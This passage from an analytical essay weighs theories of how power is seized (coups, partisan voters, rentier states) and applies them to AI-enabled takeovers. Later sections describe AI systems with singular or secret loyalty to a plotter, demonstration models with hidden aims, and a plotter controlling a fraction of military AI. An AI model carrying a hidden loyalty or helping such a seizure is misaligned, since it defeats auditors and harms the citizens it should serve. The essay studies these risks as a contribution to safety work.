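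In August 1991 a committee that included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. The committee had the support of top military leaders and controlled state television, yet it collapsed within three days. It failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who climbed onto a tank and denounced the coup, and state television news showed him doing it. At the committee's own press conference, the Soviet vice-president's hands shook. Commanders who might have obeyed a government that was clearly in charge therefore had reason to delay, and the defence minister eventually pulled the troops out.

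People who give the public more credit point to the crowds that gathered around the Russian parliament building. Singh's account can explain the crowds' effect, because they made soldiers less likely to obey an order to attack, and every commander could see that. But the soldiers may also have refused because they did not want to kill civilians, whatever they thought other units would do.

In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz argues that Singh's theory can explain too much if every failed coup counts as a failure to persuade. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over the state broadcaster and another television station and still lost. Singh would answer that controlling the stations is not enough because the message must also be credible. Rabinowitz replies that credibility may depend on something more basic, such as whether the army thinks the government is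 legitimate. She also cites a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana, which Singh uses as evidence for his theory. The plotters created a good deal of confusion, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them anyway.

Loyalty and expectations are hard to separate in practice, because widespread loyalty can deter even officers who feel none themselves.

### Civilians who go looking for soldiers

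Another objection is that civilians often start coups. In *Politicians at Arms* (2019), Drew Holland Kinney used British diplomatic records and Arabic memoirs to study two cases. In Iraq in 1936, the politician Hikmat Suleyman and his movement encouraged General Bakr Sidqi to overthrow the prime minister and hand the government to Suleyman. In Syria in 1951, the politician Akram al-Hawrani helped Colonel Adib al-Shishakli remove the prime minister. Both politicians found their rivals intolerable but could not beat them in fair elections, so they recruited officers who agreed with them.

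Kinney's essay in Jadaliyya finds that civilians were behind most of the Middle East's coups. In Turkey in the 1950s, plotters sought the support of the opposition leader, İsmet İnönü, before acting. He turned them away and began to consider the idea only in 1959 and 1960, as the government grew more autocratic. The army took power in May 1960. At least some officers, then, thought they needed a civilian's approval.

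Salah Ben Hammou found some form of civilian support in 189 of 242 successful coups since 1950, or 78 per cent (*Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug — It’s a Feature*, Baker Institute). In Sudan in 2021, for example, members of the transitional government organized protests calling on the army to intervene, and within days it did. In most of the coups without civilian support, members of a junta threw out their own leader.

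Defenders of the insider view can fairly reply that soldiers still lead most coups. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identified the leaders of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020 and found that civilians led only a small number. Ben Hammou's figure also includes people who rallied to the new rulers or took jobs under them after the coup, which is what one would expect of people who wait to see who wins. Because he counted only successful coups, his data cannot show whether civilian support makes success more likely.

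Civilians who help start a coup may have no leverage over the people who carry it out, and so may not get what they wanted. According to openDemocracy, parts of the middle class backed coups in Argentina, Uruguay, Brazil and Chile in the 1960s and 1970s, and many of the instigators then lost their own civil liberties to military rulers.

Kinney's cases fit the coordination account better than they first appear to. He argues that an invitation from politicians changes how soldiers see their opportunity to intervene. In the example above, a party leader's approval could raise an officer's estimate of the chance of success from 60 to 80 per cent, which would lead the officer to join instead of waiting. But the view then has to count party leaders, ministers and others whose word changes what officers expect as insiders, along with soldiers. Suleyman, Hawrani and İnönü were all professional politicians,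 so their cases provide little evidence about whether a whole social class could change officers' expectations in the same way.

### What this view predicts about AI

If armed insiders settle most seizures, public opinion surveys would be a poor guide to whether an AI-enabled seizure could succeed. It would be more useful to know who controls the weapons, communications networks and most capable AI models, and whether each of these people expects the others to obey. In a state-led seizure, these people might be generals and the heads of security agencies. In a developer-led one, they would include the engineers who can change how a model behaves or shut it down.

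The earlier example gives a rough idea of how automation might affect officers' choices. Suppose machines make up half of a country's armed force, and every officer knows the machines will follow the plotter. An officer who will join only if he expects more than 75 per cent of the whole force to join then needs to expect just over half of his human colleagues to do so. If machines make up more than 75 per cent of the force, he doesn't need to expect any of them to join.

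Machines can also make a coup less likely. If officers know that a quarter of the force consists of machines that will refuse an illegal order, they know that at most 75 per cent of it could join, and no officer with those payoffs would take part. This protection depends on officers believing that the machines will refuse, so it would help to have outsiders who could inspect the systems and publish what they found. Secret instructions inside the machines would be dangerous because loyal officers would be counting on them to refuse orders that they would in fact obey.

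Davidson thinks this calculation is too hopeful because it treats everyone who stands aside as an obstacle. In his AXRP interview, he suggests that a plotter might need secret control of only 10 per cent of military AI systems if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Making inaction the safe default for these systems would reproduce the passivity that helped past coups succeed.

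AI could also change what officers believe about each other. Spanish commanders knew the king's voice, so they could take his call as genuine. If convincing forgeries were common, officers might obey a false order, or distrust every order and wait. Waiting would favour whoever already held power, who is more likely to be a head of government than a company's chief executive.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to a mature democracy. Nearly three quarters of coup attempts since 1946 were in dictatorships, according to research on failed coups by Timoneda and co-authors. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, argues that game-theoretic analysis should start from a country's history, since a coup where coups are routine is very different from one that breaks with everything people regard as legitimate. In Singh's terms, officers in a country that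 has never had a coup start out thinking that one has almost no chance of success, and it would take an extraordinary amount of evidence to raise their estimate to 75 per cent.

People who wait at first may not keep waiting. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through much of society, because the country could not function without the people who had stopped cooperating. The insider view explains the first few days of a seizure better than the years that follow.

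This view also explains much less about executive aggrandizement, in which officers never face a single night when they have to choose a side. Voters usually get at least one chance to remove the leader before the process is complete, and officers' expectations of one another cannot explain why many of those voters keep him.

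## The view that partisans let their own leader take control

An elected leader who removes the checks on power step by step usually still has to win votes. In *Polarization versus Democracy*, Milan Svolik argues that such leaders have become the most common cause of democratic breakdown since the Cold War, and that voters in polarized countries allow it because they put their party's interests first. On this view, a country facing a takeover would divide by party much more than by class, and most of the leader's voters would sincerely say they value democracy.

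### What it costs to desert a leader

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, describe the voter's choice as a trade-off. Each candidate has a cost to the voter, and the voter picks the candidate with the lower one:

cost = weight of the issue × (distance between voter and candidate)² + penalty for undemocratic conduct

Suppose policies run from 0 on the left to 10 on the right, the issue has a weight of 1, and the candidates stand at 4 and 6. If both respect democratic rules, everyone above 5 votes for the candidate on the right. Suppose the right-wing candidate then promises to ignore the courts, and every voter counts this as a penalty of 4. A voter at 5.5 preferred this candidate's policies by only 2, so this voter switches to the other candidate. A voter at 7 preferred them by 8 and stays. The right-wing candidate loses the voters between 5 and 6.

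If the candidates stand at 2 and 8 instead, the voter at 5.5 prefers the right-wing candidate's policies by 6 and stays too. Only voters between 5 and about 5.3 desert. People dislike the attack on the courts as much as before, but the left-wing candidate is now a much worse alternative for them.

Leaders can take advantage of this through executive aggrandizement, because each step is small. With the candidates back at 4 and 6, a step that voters count as a penalty of 1 drives away only the voters between 5 and 5.25. A leader who takes four such steps over several terms may never lose more than that at any one election, provided voters have got used to the earlier steps. Many of the steps are also legal and have a respectable justification, such as preventing electoral fraud.

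### How many voters desert

To measure the trade-off, Graham and Svolik surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,691 Americans in August and September 2018. Each respondent made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature, whose age, profession, party, policies and other features varied at random. In seven of the choices, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as wanting to prosecute journalists or saying the governor should ignore rulings by judges from the other party. In an earlier round of the survey, the vast majority of respondents had correctly rated these positions as undemocratic.

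When a Democrat faced a Republican and neither held an undemocratic position, 63.1 per cent of respondents chose their own party's candidate. When only their own party's candidate held such a position, 54.8 per cent still did. So about 13 per cent of the people who would otherwise have chosen their party's candidate did not.

Strength of partisanship made a large difference. Independents who leaned towards a party deserted in large enough numbers to defeat its undemocratic candidate, ordinary party identifiers split about evenly, and most strong partisans stayed. Democrats and Republicans behaved much alike. Policy views mattered too:

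| Voters or contests | Vote share an undemocratic candidate loses |
|---|---|
| All contests | 11.7 points |
| Voters who see little policy difference between the candidates | 12.9 points |
| Voters who see the largest policy differences | 3.0 points (possibly zero) |
| Contests most like real elections | 3.5 points |

Graham and Svolik's main results do not divide voters by age or education, so they cannot show whether graduates or young people are quicker to abandon their own leader. The results also only partly support the claim that party matters more than class. In the study's estimates, democratic conduct carried 18 per cent of the weight in voters' decisions, party 22 per cent, economic policy 27 per cent and social policy 33 per cent. Someone who keeps supporting an undemocratic leader because of his tax policy may be following an economic interest.

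A desertion rate of 13 per cent could still decide an election. A leader who won with 52 per cent of a two-party vote and then lost 13 per cent of those voters to the rival would fall to about 45 per cent. Graham and Svolik are more pessimistic because the loss is only 3.5 points in contests where the two parties' candidates differ on policy in the usual directions (the last row of the table). A loss that small changes the result only if the candidate would otherwise have won by less than about 7 points, and only 5 per cent of US House districts were that close in 2016.

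Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, Montana's 2017 special election for the US House. The Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter the day before the vote. Most absentee voters had already sent in their ballots, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with people who voted on election day. The assault lowered Gianforte's support among election-day voters by about 3.6 points, mostly in politically moderate precincts, but he still won. Assaulting a reporter is much less serious than closing a legislature, so voters might react more strongly to an open seizure of power. But the candidates in the experiment were invented, and nobody had years of loyalty to them, so it may overstate how readily people would abandon a real leader.

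Americans usually vote for several offices at once, which may make it easier to desert an undemocratic candidate from their own party, since they can still support the party in other races. Huang, Lovett and Helmke found that respondents were less willing to trade away democracy when several races appeared on the ballot, and data from the 2022 midterm elections were consistent with this. The finding is less reassuring when the undemocratic candidate is the president, because no other office on the ballot can make up for losing the presidency.

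### Fear that the other side will cheat first

Some voters may tolerate violations because they think their opponents are about to commit worse ones. Braley, Lenz, Adjodah and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* by asking 1,973 Americans about seven undemocratic actions, such as banning rallies or limiting polling stations. Dizikes (2023) reports in *False assumptions about election malfeasance could create a 'death spiral' for democracy* that Democrats on average thought Republicans would accept 5.0 of the seven, while Republicans themselves accepted 1.2. Republicans thought Democrats would accept 5.2, while Democrats accepted 1.5. Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy*, had found that both sides misjudged each other in a similar way among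 2,200 Americans.

The people who feared their opponents most were also the most willing to break the rules themselves. In a blog post about the study, Braley and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. But reassurance would be useless in a true prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. Their argument works better if both sides prefer fair competition to any other outcome. Suppose a voter values fair play by both parties at 3, cheating by their own party alone at 2, by both at 1, and by the opponents alone at 0. This voter wants their party to keep the rules if they think the opponents are less likely than not to cheat, and to cheat first if they think the chance is above one half.

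If partisans accept rule-breaking partly because they fear the other side will break the rules, correcting that fear should make them less accepting. In two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 people, Braley and colleagues asked partisans what they thought the other side would do, then told some of them how members of that party had actually answered. In one of the experiments, people who weren't told rated their opponents' willingness to break the rules at 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people who were told rated it at 0.40. Those who were told also became less willing to break the rules themselves or to vote for candidates who did. Braley and colleagues report that their method also reduced anti-democratic attitudes in a Stanford project with 32,059 participants, by more than any of the other 24 finalists did.

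The effect may disappear during a political campaign. In *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, Druckman (2023) found that a correction had no effect when people also received information that disputed it or told a conflicting story. A leader seeking more power would supply plenty of such information. The corrections also describe ordinary voters, and people may be more afraid of the opposing party's politicians, who could change the rules.

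### Violations that supporters do not see

Graham and Svolik's respondents recognized undemocratic acts in the abstract, but voters may find this harder when their own party is responsible. *Perceived Democraticness of Parties From Citizens’ Perspectives* describes a Canadian experiment that reminded people of parties' undemocratic behaviour around the 2022 trucker convoy. Voters did not lower their opinion of their own party's commitment to democracy. Those with strong views about the convoy did lower their opinion of an opposing party, though the researchers had not predicted this.

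Under Viktor Orbán, Hungarians also saw the same changes differently. Research reviewed in *Political participation in an electoral autocracy* found that voters for his party, Fidesz, accepted giving the election winner extra seats if this made government more stable. Many of Orbán's reforms looked acceptable one at a time, and people who think a reform is legitimate don't see themselves as choosing between democracy and their party's interests.

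In American surveys from 2006 to 2021, members of both parties were more supportive of violating democratic norms when their own side held the White House, according to *It's Not Just Trump*. The gap grew during both the Obama and Trump administrations. One suggested cause is that a president's supporters get frustrated with checks that stop him from getting things done, and may want to remove them.

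Ideology seems to matter less than who benefits. PsyPost's *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party* covers two experiments by the researcher Teas. Republicans were more tolerant than Democrats of restrictions on postal ballots, but not of closing polling places, which suggests that the difference was about postal voting rather than a general indifference to democracy.

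*Uncommon and nonpartisan* reports a more hopeful result, that Democrats and Republicans overwhelmingly reject norm violations. The main exception was that strong Republicans were more willing to put party above the Constitution in a contested election. The result is consistent with Graham and Svolik, who expected people to endorse democracy when they give up nothing by doing so. It also suggests that leaders can weaken democracy without first persuading their voters that weakening it is a good idea.

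Partisans may also pull away from their party without voting against it. *How Violations of Electoral Integrity Undermine Partisan Attachments* (Aarslew 2026) reports three experiments in which few people would vote against their party for undermining an election, but many felt less attached to it, and some became less hostile to the other side. Their feelings changed mainly when the news came from a source on their own side. A leader who controls the media his supporters trust could keep most of that news from them.

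### When the incumbent loses

Voters removed Poland's Law and Justice party from power in 2023 and Hungary's Viktor Orbán in 2026. These were two of the best-known European governments accused of undermining democracy, and such governments should be hard to vote out if most partisans stay loyal.

Law and Justice had governed since 2015 and had taken control of public television and much of the judiciary. In October 2023 it came first with 35 per cent of the vote but lost its majority. Its vote fell only slightly, from about 8.1 million in 2019 to about 7.6 million. Turnout rose from 62 to 74 per cent, and the whole net increase in votes went to other parties. The party's supporters mostly stayed with it, more or less as Graham and Svolik would predict, but they were outvoted.

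Hungary looks different. Orbán had governed for sixteen years when Péter Magyar's Tisza party beat him in April 2026. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a brief from the campaign network D-Hub, reports that Tisza won 55.3 per cent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats. Orbán's party, Fidesz, fell from 54.1 to 36.7 per cent, while turnout rose by about 9 points to 79 per cent. If the electorate stayed about the same size, the share of eligible Hungarians who voted for Fidesz fell from roughly 38 to 29 per cent, so the party lost nearly a quarter of its votes. New voters for other parties cannot explain that loss.

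The totals do not show how many of those people switched to Tisza and how many stayed at home or died. D-Hub describes Magyar's voters as a mix of existing opposition supporters, people who had not voted before and disillusioned former Fidesz voters. They won even though, according to To Vima's *Ουγγαρία* (2026), the electoral law meant Tisza needed about 5 per cent more votes than Fidesz for a simple majority. Orbán also controlled the public media and had the support of most private outlets.

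Magyar was unusually easy for a Fidesz voter to choose. He had belonged to the party until he broke with it in 2024 (MercoPress, *Hungría*, 2026), and he led a centre-right party. In the earlier example, this is like moving the rival candidate from 2 to 4, so Orbán's voters gave up much less by deserting him. Someone from their own side was also telling them what had gone wrong, which fits Aarslew's finding about trusted sources.

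Hungarian voters may have removed Orban for reasons other than democracy, however. Geo News's *Magyar ends Trump-backed Orban's 16-year rule in major Hungary election upset* (2026) says they were tired of economic stagnation, international isolation and oligarchs getting rich. *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding* (2024), a review of twelve countries, casts doubt on whether economic disappointment generally explains why voters elect leaders like him, but such disappointment could still help explain why voters remove them.

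Orbán kept the support of much of his party even after the defeat. Some former loyalists wanted him to leave politics, but Fidesz re-elected him as leader in June, as Jutarnji list reported in *Orban se nakon sloma vratio u velikom stilu* (2026).

### An elected leader and a company head

Suppose an elected head of government replaced civil servants with AI systems that obeyed only the leader's office. The partisan view predicts that most of the leader's voters would accept it. In Graham and Svolik's experiments, a candidate lost 10.5 points for wanting the governor to rule by executive order, compared with 16.1 points for prosecuting journalists. Replacing officials looks more like ruling by executive order. The leader could present it as a way to save money, or to stop bureaucrats from blocking what people had voted for, which would appeal to the frustration described in *It's Not Just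 Trump*. Independents and weak partisans would be the most likely to withdraw their support. The experiments did not cover AI, so all of this is extrapolation.

Advanced AI might also help such a leader keep supporters afraid of the opposition by tailoring messages to each of them. Druckman's result suggests that simple reassurance would do little to counter this. But present-day AI did not keep Orbán in power. According to D-Hub's brief, his AI propaganda failed to persuade, and Magyar used it as material for his own campaign.

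The chief executive of an AI company would start with no partisans. People may like the company's products and even tell pollsters they trust it, but they would not lose their preferred taxes or immigration policy if its chief executive failed to take over the country. In Graham and Svolik's terms, people would punish the undemocratic conduct and have nothing to weigh against it. *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* also cites earlier research in which people sometimes accepted undemocratic acts by politicians who had come to power democratically, especially if they already supported them. An unelected chief executive could not benefit from that tolerance.

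The obvious way for a technology company's chief executive to gain some popular support would be to ally with a party leader. In Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues that large technology firms and populist politicians both already dislike regulators and independent courts, but he offers no evidence about voters. If the politician's supporters did accept the company as an ally, they would probably still be loyal to the politician, and the chief executive could lose their support as soon as the two leaders fell out.

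Hungarians were able to remove Orbán because officials counted the ballots and he accepted the result. A leader whose AI systems ran the electoral commission might not need to win back lost voters.

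## The view that advanced AI would make supporters unnecessary

Landowners, army officers and party loyalists can affect a takeover because a ruler needs at least some of them. Several writers on AI think this dependence could end. If machines did the fighting, administration and most paid work, a ruler could ignore what nearly everyone else wanted.

In September 2026 Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving only his own views, argued that autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and police, automated offices could replace officials, and data centres could supply the revenue that now comes from taxpayers. In his view, ordinary people would then have little or nothing to bargain with, even if they still voted.

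Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think states and companies look after people largely because people produce wealth and can threaten those in charge. They call it the "intelligence curse" when powerful actors get general AI and lose these reasons to invest in people. One precedent they cite is ancient metalworking. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could carry bronze weapons, and this elite dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry armies, and power spread more widely. Drago and Laine think AI could reverse that change.

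Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. Governments would adopt AI because it was cheaper than staff, easier to control, and already used by rival states. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft, interpret and carry out laws. Nobody seizes power in this account, but anyone who later tried to would need to persuade far fewer people.

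### How people would lose their leverage

Advanced AI would make supporters unnecessary only if it could do their work, institutions handed that work over to it, and the systems obeyed the ruler instead of the law. The usual ways of resisting would then be much less effective.

A commander with enough obedient machines could send them in place of soldiers who refused to fire. An automated office would have no officials to refuse an order or warn a journalist.

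Strikes would also do less damage. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century. As a crude guide, a strike by half the workforce might therefore stop 30 per cent of output. If labour's share fell to 4 per cent, the same strike would stop about 2 per cent, unless the strikers ran something vital such as the power grid.

Tax resistance by the public would also matter less to a government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies. But those companies could greatly harm the government by withholding their taxes, so some of the public's leverage would pass to them.

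Writers differ on how likely this is. Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under highly concentrated AI wealth as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

### Whom the machines would obey

Replacing people helps a would-be ruler only if the replacements are loyal. Forethought names three risk factors, and each would take leverage from different people:

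- **Singular loyalty:** AI systems openly take their orders from one leader or a very small group. Soldiers and officials lose the power to refuse, because the systems that replaced them will not.
- **Secret loyalty:** AI systems appear to serve an institution but actually serve somebody else. Legislators, generals and auditors lose the chance to object, because they do not know what they are approving.
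- **Exclusive access:** A few people control AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyber offence or weapons design. Opposition parties, regulators and rival companies lose the ability to compete with them.

A head of government already has the authority to ask for AI systems that are openly loyal to them. The head of an AI company can ask for such systems inside the company, but has no legitimate authority over a country's army. A seizure of power led by an AI developer would therefore be more likely to depend on secretly loyal systems or exclusive access to advanced AI.

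Forethought does not expect AI to obey institutional leaders blindly by default. Governments and militaries would face pressure to buy systems that follow the law. But leaders have reasons to want obedient systems even if they don't plan to seize power, and a war or other emergency could cut checks short. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about what the law requires.

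Secret loyalty is the most speculative of the three. Researchers have already built demonstration models with hidden aims, but Forethought described this kind of deception in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. The group worries that AI could eventually do the work of hiding a loyalty, so that no engineer would need to be involved or be able to report it. Auditors' tools should improve too, and nobody knows whether concealment or detection would be ahead.

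### What a ruler pays as the coalition shrinks

Political scientists had worked out how rulers treat people they do not need long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, a ruler can spend money on private rewards, which only supporters receive, or on public goods such as honest courts and national defence, which benefit everyone. If the ruler spends a fixed sum *R* entirely on private rewards for a winning coalition of *W* people, each of them gets

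*R* ÷ *W*

In their example, a ruler can either divide $1,000 among supporters or spend it on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the ruler needs fewer than 50 supporters, they prefer the cash because each gets more than $20. Ten supporters would get $100 each, for instance, whereas 100 supporters would get only $10 each and so would prefer the public good.

The same arithmetic shows what could happen if AI reduced the number of people a ruler needs. Suppose a country has 2 million adults and a yearly budget of $10 billion, which could buy public goods worth $15,000 to each adult.

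| Supporters needed | Private reward available to each | What supporters prefer | What everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | Public goods | Public goods worth $15,000 |
| 1,000 | $10 million | Private rewards | Nothing |
| 10 | $1 billion | Private rewards | Nothing |

People outside the coalition lose everything once the ruler needs fewer than about 667,000 supporters. A further fall from 1,000 supporters to 10 changes only how much the remaining insiders can get. On this reasoning, most citizens could suffer before AI had replaced nearly everyone. In the full model the change is more gradual, because rulers provide a mix of public and private goods, and the public share falls as the coalition shrinks.

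The $1 billion figure is also only a ceiling, because the ruler keeps any money not needed to pay supporters. Suppose a rival offers each of the ten supporters $1 billion to change sides. The rival will choose a permanent coalition after taking power, but cannot promise deserters a place in it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues put a deserter's chance of a place at *W* ÷ *S*, where *S* is the size of the selectorate. If all 2 million adults are eligible for the ten places, that chance is 1 in 200,000.

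A deserter would therefore get $1 billion once and then almost certainly nothing. If supporters value each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, a payment made every year is worth ten times its yearly amount. The ruler can then match the rival's offer by paying each supporter $100 million a year, which costs $1 billion a year in total and leaves the ruler with $9 billion.

A ruler who needs a million supporters has no such advantage. Those supporters get public goods, which they would also get under a rival, even outside the rival's coalition. They lose nothing by deserting, so the ruler has to spend the whole $10 billion to match what a rival could offer.

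How much the ruler must pay supporters also depends on the size of the selectorate. If only 20 people were eligible for the ten places, a deserter would have an even chance of keeping one, and the ruler would have to pay each supporter about $182 million a year. AI might lower this amount again, because the ruler would have a nearly unlimited supply of substitutes if a machine could do a supporter's job.

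The calculation treats supporters as interchangeable and leaves out any loyalty to a constitution, a party or a cause. It also describes only how rulers stay in power, and a plotter might need many more people during the takeover than afterwards.

### When the allies can be replaced

Belonging to a ruler's small coalition looks very attractive, but only while the ruler needs every member. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) show why rulers want to shrink their coalitions and why the members usually object. If a ruler cuts a coalition from ten members to five, twice as much money is available for each member who stays, but each of the original ten has only an even chance of staying. People who stand to lose a great deal will not accept that gamble unless they are confident that someone else will be removed.

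Rulers who want a purge therefore have to carry it out before the members can react. Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq on 16 July 1979. Six days later he called the government's leading figures together and announced that he had discovered a plot, which most observers think he invented. He read out the names of 68 alleged plotters one by one. Guards removed those who would not leave, and the people who remained in the room cheered. The regime later executed 22 of the 68.

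Saddam still needed guards that day, and he needed many of the people who were cheering to help run the country afterwards. Forethought argues that someone who seized power with advanced AI could eventually replace every human helper, including their closest allies. A plotter can promise not to do this, but nobody can enforce the promise once the plotter is in power. Voters who promise to keep taxes low face the same commitment problem.

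Suppose a potential ally has 5 now. The plotter offers 50 for help with a seizure, but the ally will lose 100 if the new ruler later discards them. If *p* is the chance of being discarded, joining is worth

50 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*

which is greater than 5 only when *p* is below 30 per cent. An ally who expected a 5 per cent chance of being discarded in each year would pass that limit within seven years.

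A plotter could raise the limit to about 82 per cent by offering a reward of 500, but the ally would have to trust the plotter to pay it and, once in power, not to take it back. Some real power over the new regime would be safer for the ally than money. An ally might insist, for example, that the military's AI systems accept major orders only if both the ally and the ruler approve them. But a ruler who agreed to this would still need the ally's support.

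How long the ally remained useful would also matter. A general whom machines could replace next year would have more reason to worry than an engineer whom the plotter would need for a decade. Both would have to decide whether to help early, while the plotter still needed them, because refusing later might achieve nothing.

### Resist the seizure or race to join it

If most allies could expect the ruler to discard them eventually, powerful people would seem to have good reason to prevent a seizure. Forethought hopes they will see this while nobody knows who will be in a position to take control. A senator, a general and a technology executive would all be safer if none of them could rule alone. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also argues that most powerful people would rather prevent a seizure than risk losing out to a rival.

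But the 30 per cent limit applies only if an ally who refuses keeps the 5. Suppose instead that the seizure will succeed whatever the ally does, and that anyone who stays out will lose 20. Joining is then the better choice if the chance of being discarded is below about 47 per cent. If outsiders expect to lose 100, as discarded allies do, joining is better unless the ruler is certain to discard them. Fear of the new ruler could therefore lead the same person to oppose a seizure that seemed avoidable but join one that seemed inevitable.

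In Singh's account of coups, officers similarly try to end up on the winning side. Those who do can usually expect the new ruler to need an army, whereas an ally who backs the winner of an AI-enabled seizure could still lose everything later if AI makes supporters unnecessary.

Resistance would also require people with different interests to work together. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a conflict between people whom AI threatens to replace and those who want to deploy it without restrictions. The two sides fight a series of battles, and a divided side can bring only part of its strength to each one.

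Their formula can also describe elites who face a single plotter with twice their combined strength. United, the elites win one time in three. Split into two camps, they win about 24 per cent of the time, and in five camps only 10 per cent. (The formula is an assumption about how conflicts work, so only the general pattern is of much interest.)

In the model, each member decides whether unity is worth what they must contribute to it. Uniting five camps into one raises the chance of winning by about 23 percentage points, so an executive who would gain 100 from stopping the plotter should be willing to contribute up to 23 to a common defence. An executive who sees only a one in four chance of being a victim should contribute no more than about 6. Park and Tegmark therefore expect a movement to stay divided when its members think the danger is distant, affects somebody else, or can no longer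 be stopped.

They illustrate this with digital artists. In 2022, many artists thought image generators were overhyped and decided to wait, but the tools had improved greatly by the following year. Business leaders and officials are better informed than most people, but they could make the same mistake if AI replaced other people's staff before their own.

Elites seem most likely to resist early, when several of them could plausibly end up in charge and none is far ahead. Once there was a clear leader, that leader would have less to gain from shared safeguards, and the others would have more reason to try to join the leader. The others might also not realize how far behind they were. 80,000 Hours warns that very fast AI progress or deliberate concealment could prevent people from understanding what was happening in time to act.

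### Rulers who lived on oil

No government has lived mainly on AI revenue, so the closest evidence comes from rentier states, which get much of their income from oil, minerals or other sources that need little work from their citizens. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, oil provides roughly 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5 per cent in 2022 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine expect the curse to take hold in other countries as taxes on AI companies approach oil's share of revenue in Norway and Saudi Arabia.

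Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian. One of his explanations was that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, which weakens the demand for representation. Another was that they can afford more repression.

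Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil producers may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed countries over much longer periods and asked whether each became less democratic as it came to rely more on resources. They found no such pattern, and in some of their results greater reliance went with more democracy. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil harmed democracy only after governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies, mostly in the 1970s. Before then, much of the money did not reach the rulers.

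If Andersen and Ross are right, who collects the money matters more than the amount. A government that owned the country's leading AI company might escape its dependence on taxpayers. If the government could barely tax the company, it would still depend on them, and the company's chief executive would have the independent income.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that the effect depends on whether a government faces a threat of revolution. A free press and the freedom to assemble make a country more productive, but they also help people organize against the government. A ruler who relies on taxes loses revenue by restricting these freedoms, while one who relies on oil or foreign aid loses much less. In their tests, governments with plenty of income from sources like oil or aid were more likely to respond to revolutionary threats by cutting these freedoms and becoming more authoritarian, while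 those without it tended to expand them and democratize. Income from AI could have the same effect if it didn't depend on the population's freedoms.

Rulers with similar oil income have treated their people very differently. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, where public services grew quickly, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the wealth, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

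Eibl and Hertog attribute much of this kind of difference to the threat of revolt, which gave some rulers a reason to share. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people under an AI-enabled autocracy, since the ruler could use surveillance to detect a revolt early and drones to defeat it. If they are right, such a regime would be more likely to resemble Equatorial Guinea. Its ruler could still choose to be generous, but nobody could force them to remain so.

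Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse, having had a stable democracy and a capable civil service long before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for countries that are already democratic when AI revenue arrives. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *The Intelligence Curse* questioned its comparison of Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, arguing that the two countries differ in too many other ways to show that good institutions were the reason for Norway's success.

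Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because AI would keep improving and would not run out. Rulers of oil states have also always needed soldiers to guard the wells and officials to run the ministries, so the evidence from oil covers only what happens when a ruler stops needing taxpayers. Even if Haber and Menaldo are right that this does little harm, that may be because soldiers and officials could still refuse orders.

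## The view that a seizure would still depend on many people

A ruler who wants to replace soldiers and officials with machines first needs soldiers and officials to buy the machines, test them and put them to work. Automation might one day leave most people with as little bargaining power as Dean Ball fears, but until then a would-be ruler would still depend on people who could stop the seizure, and rivals would be watching.

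### People have to install their replacements

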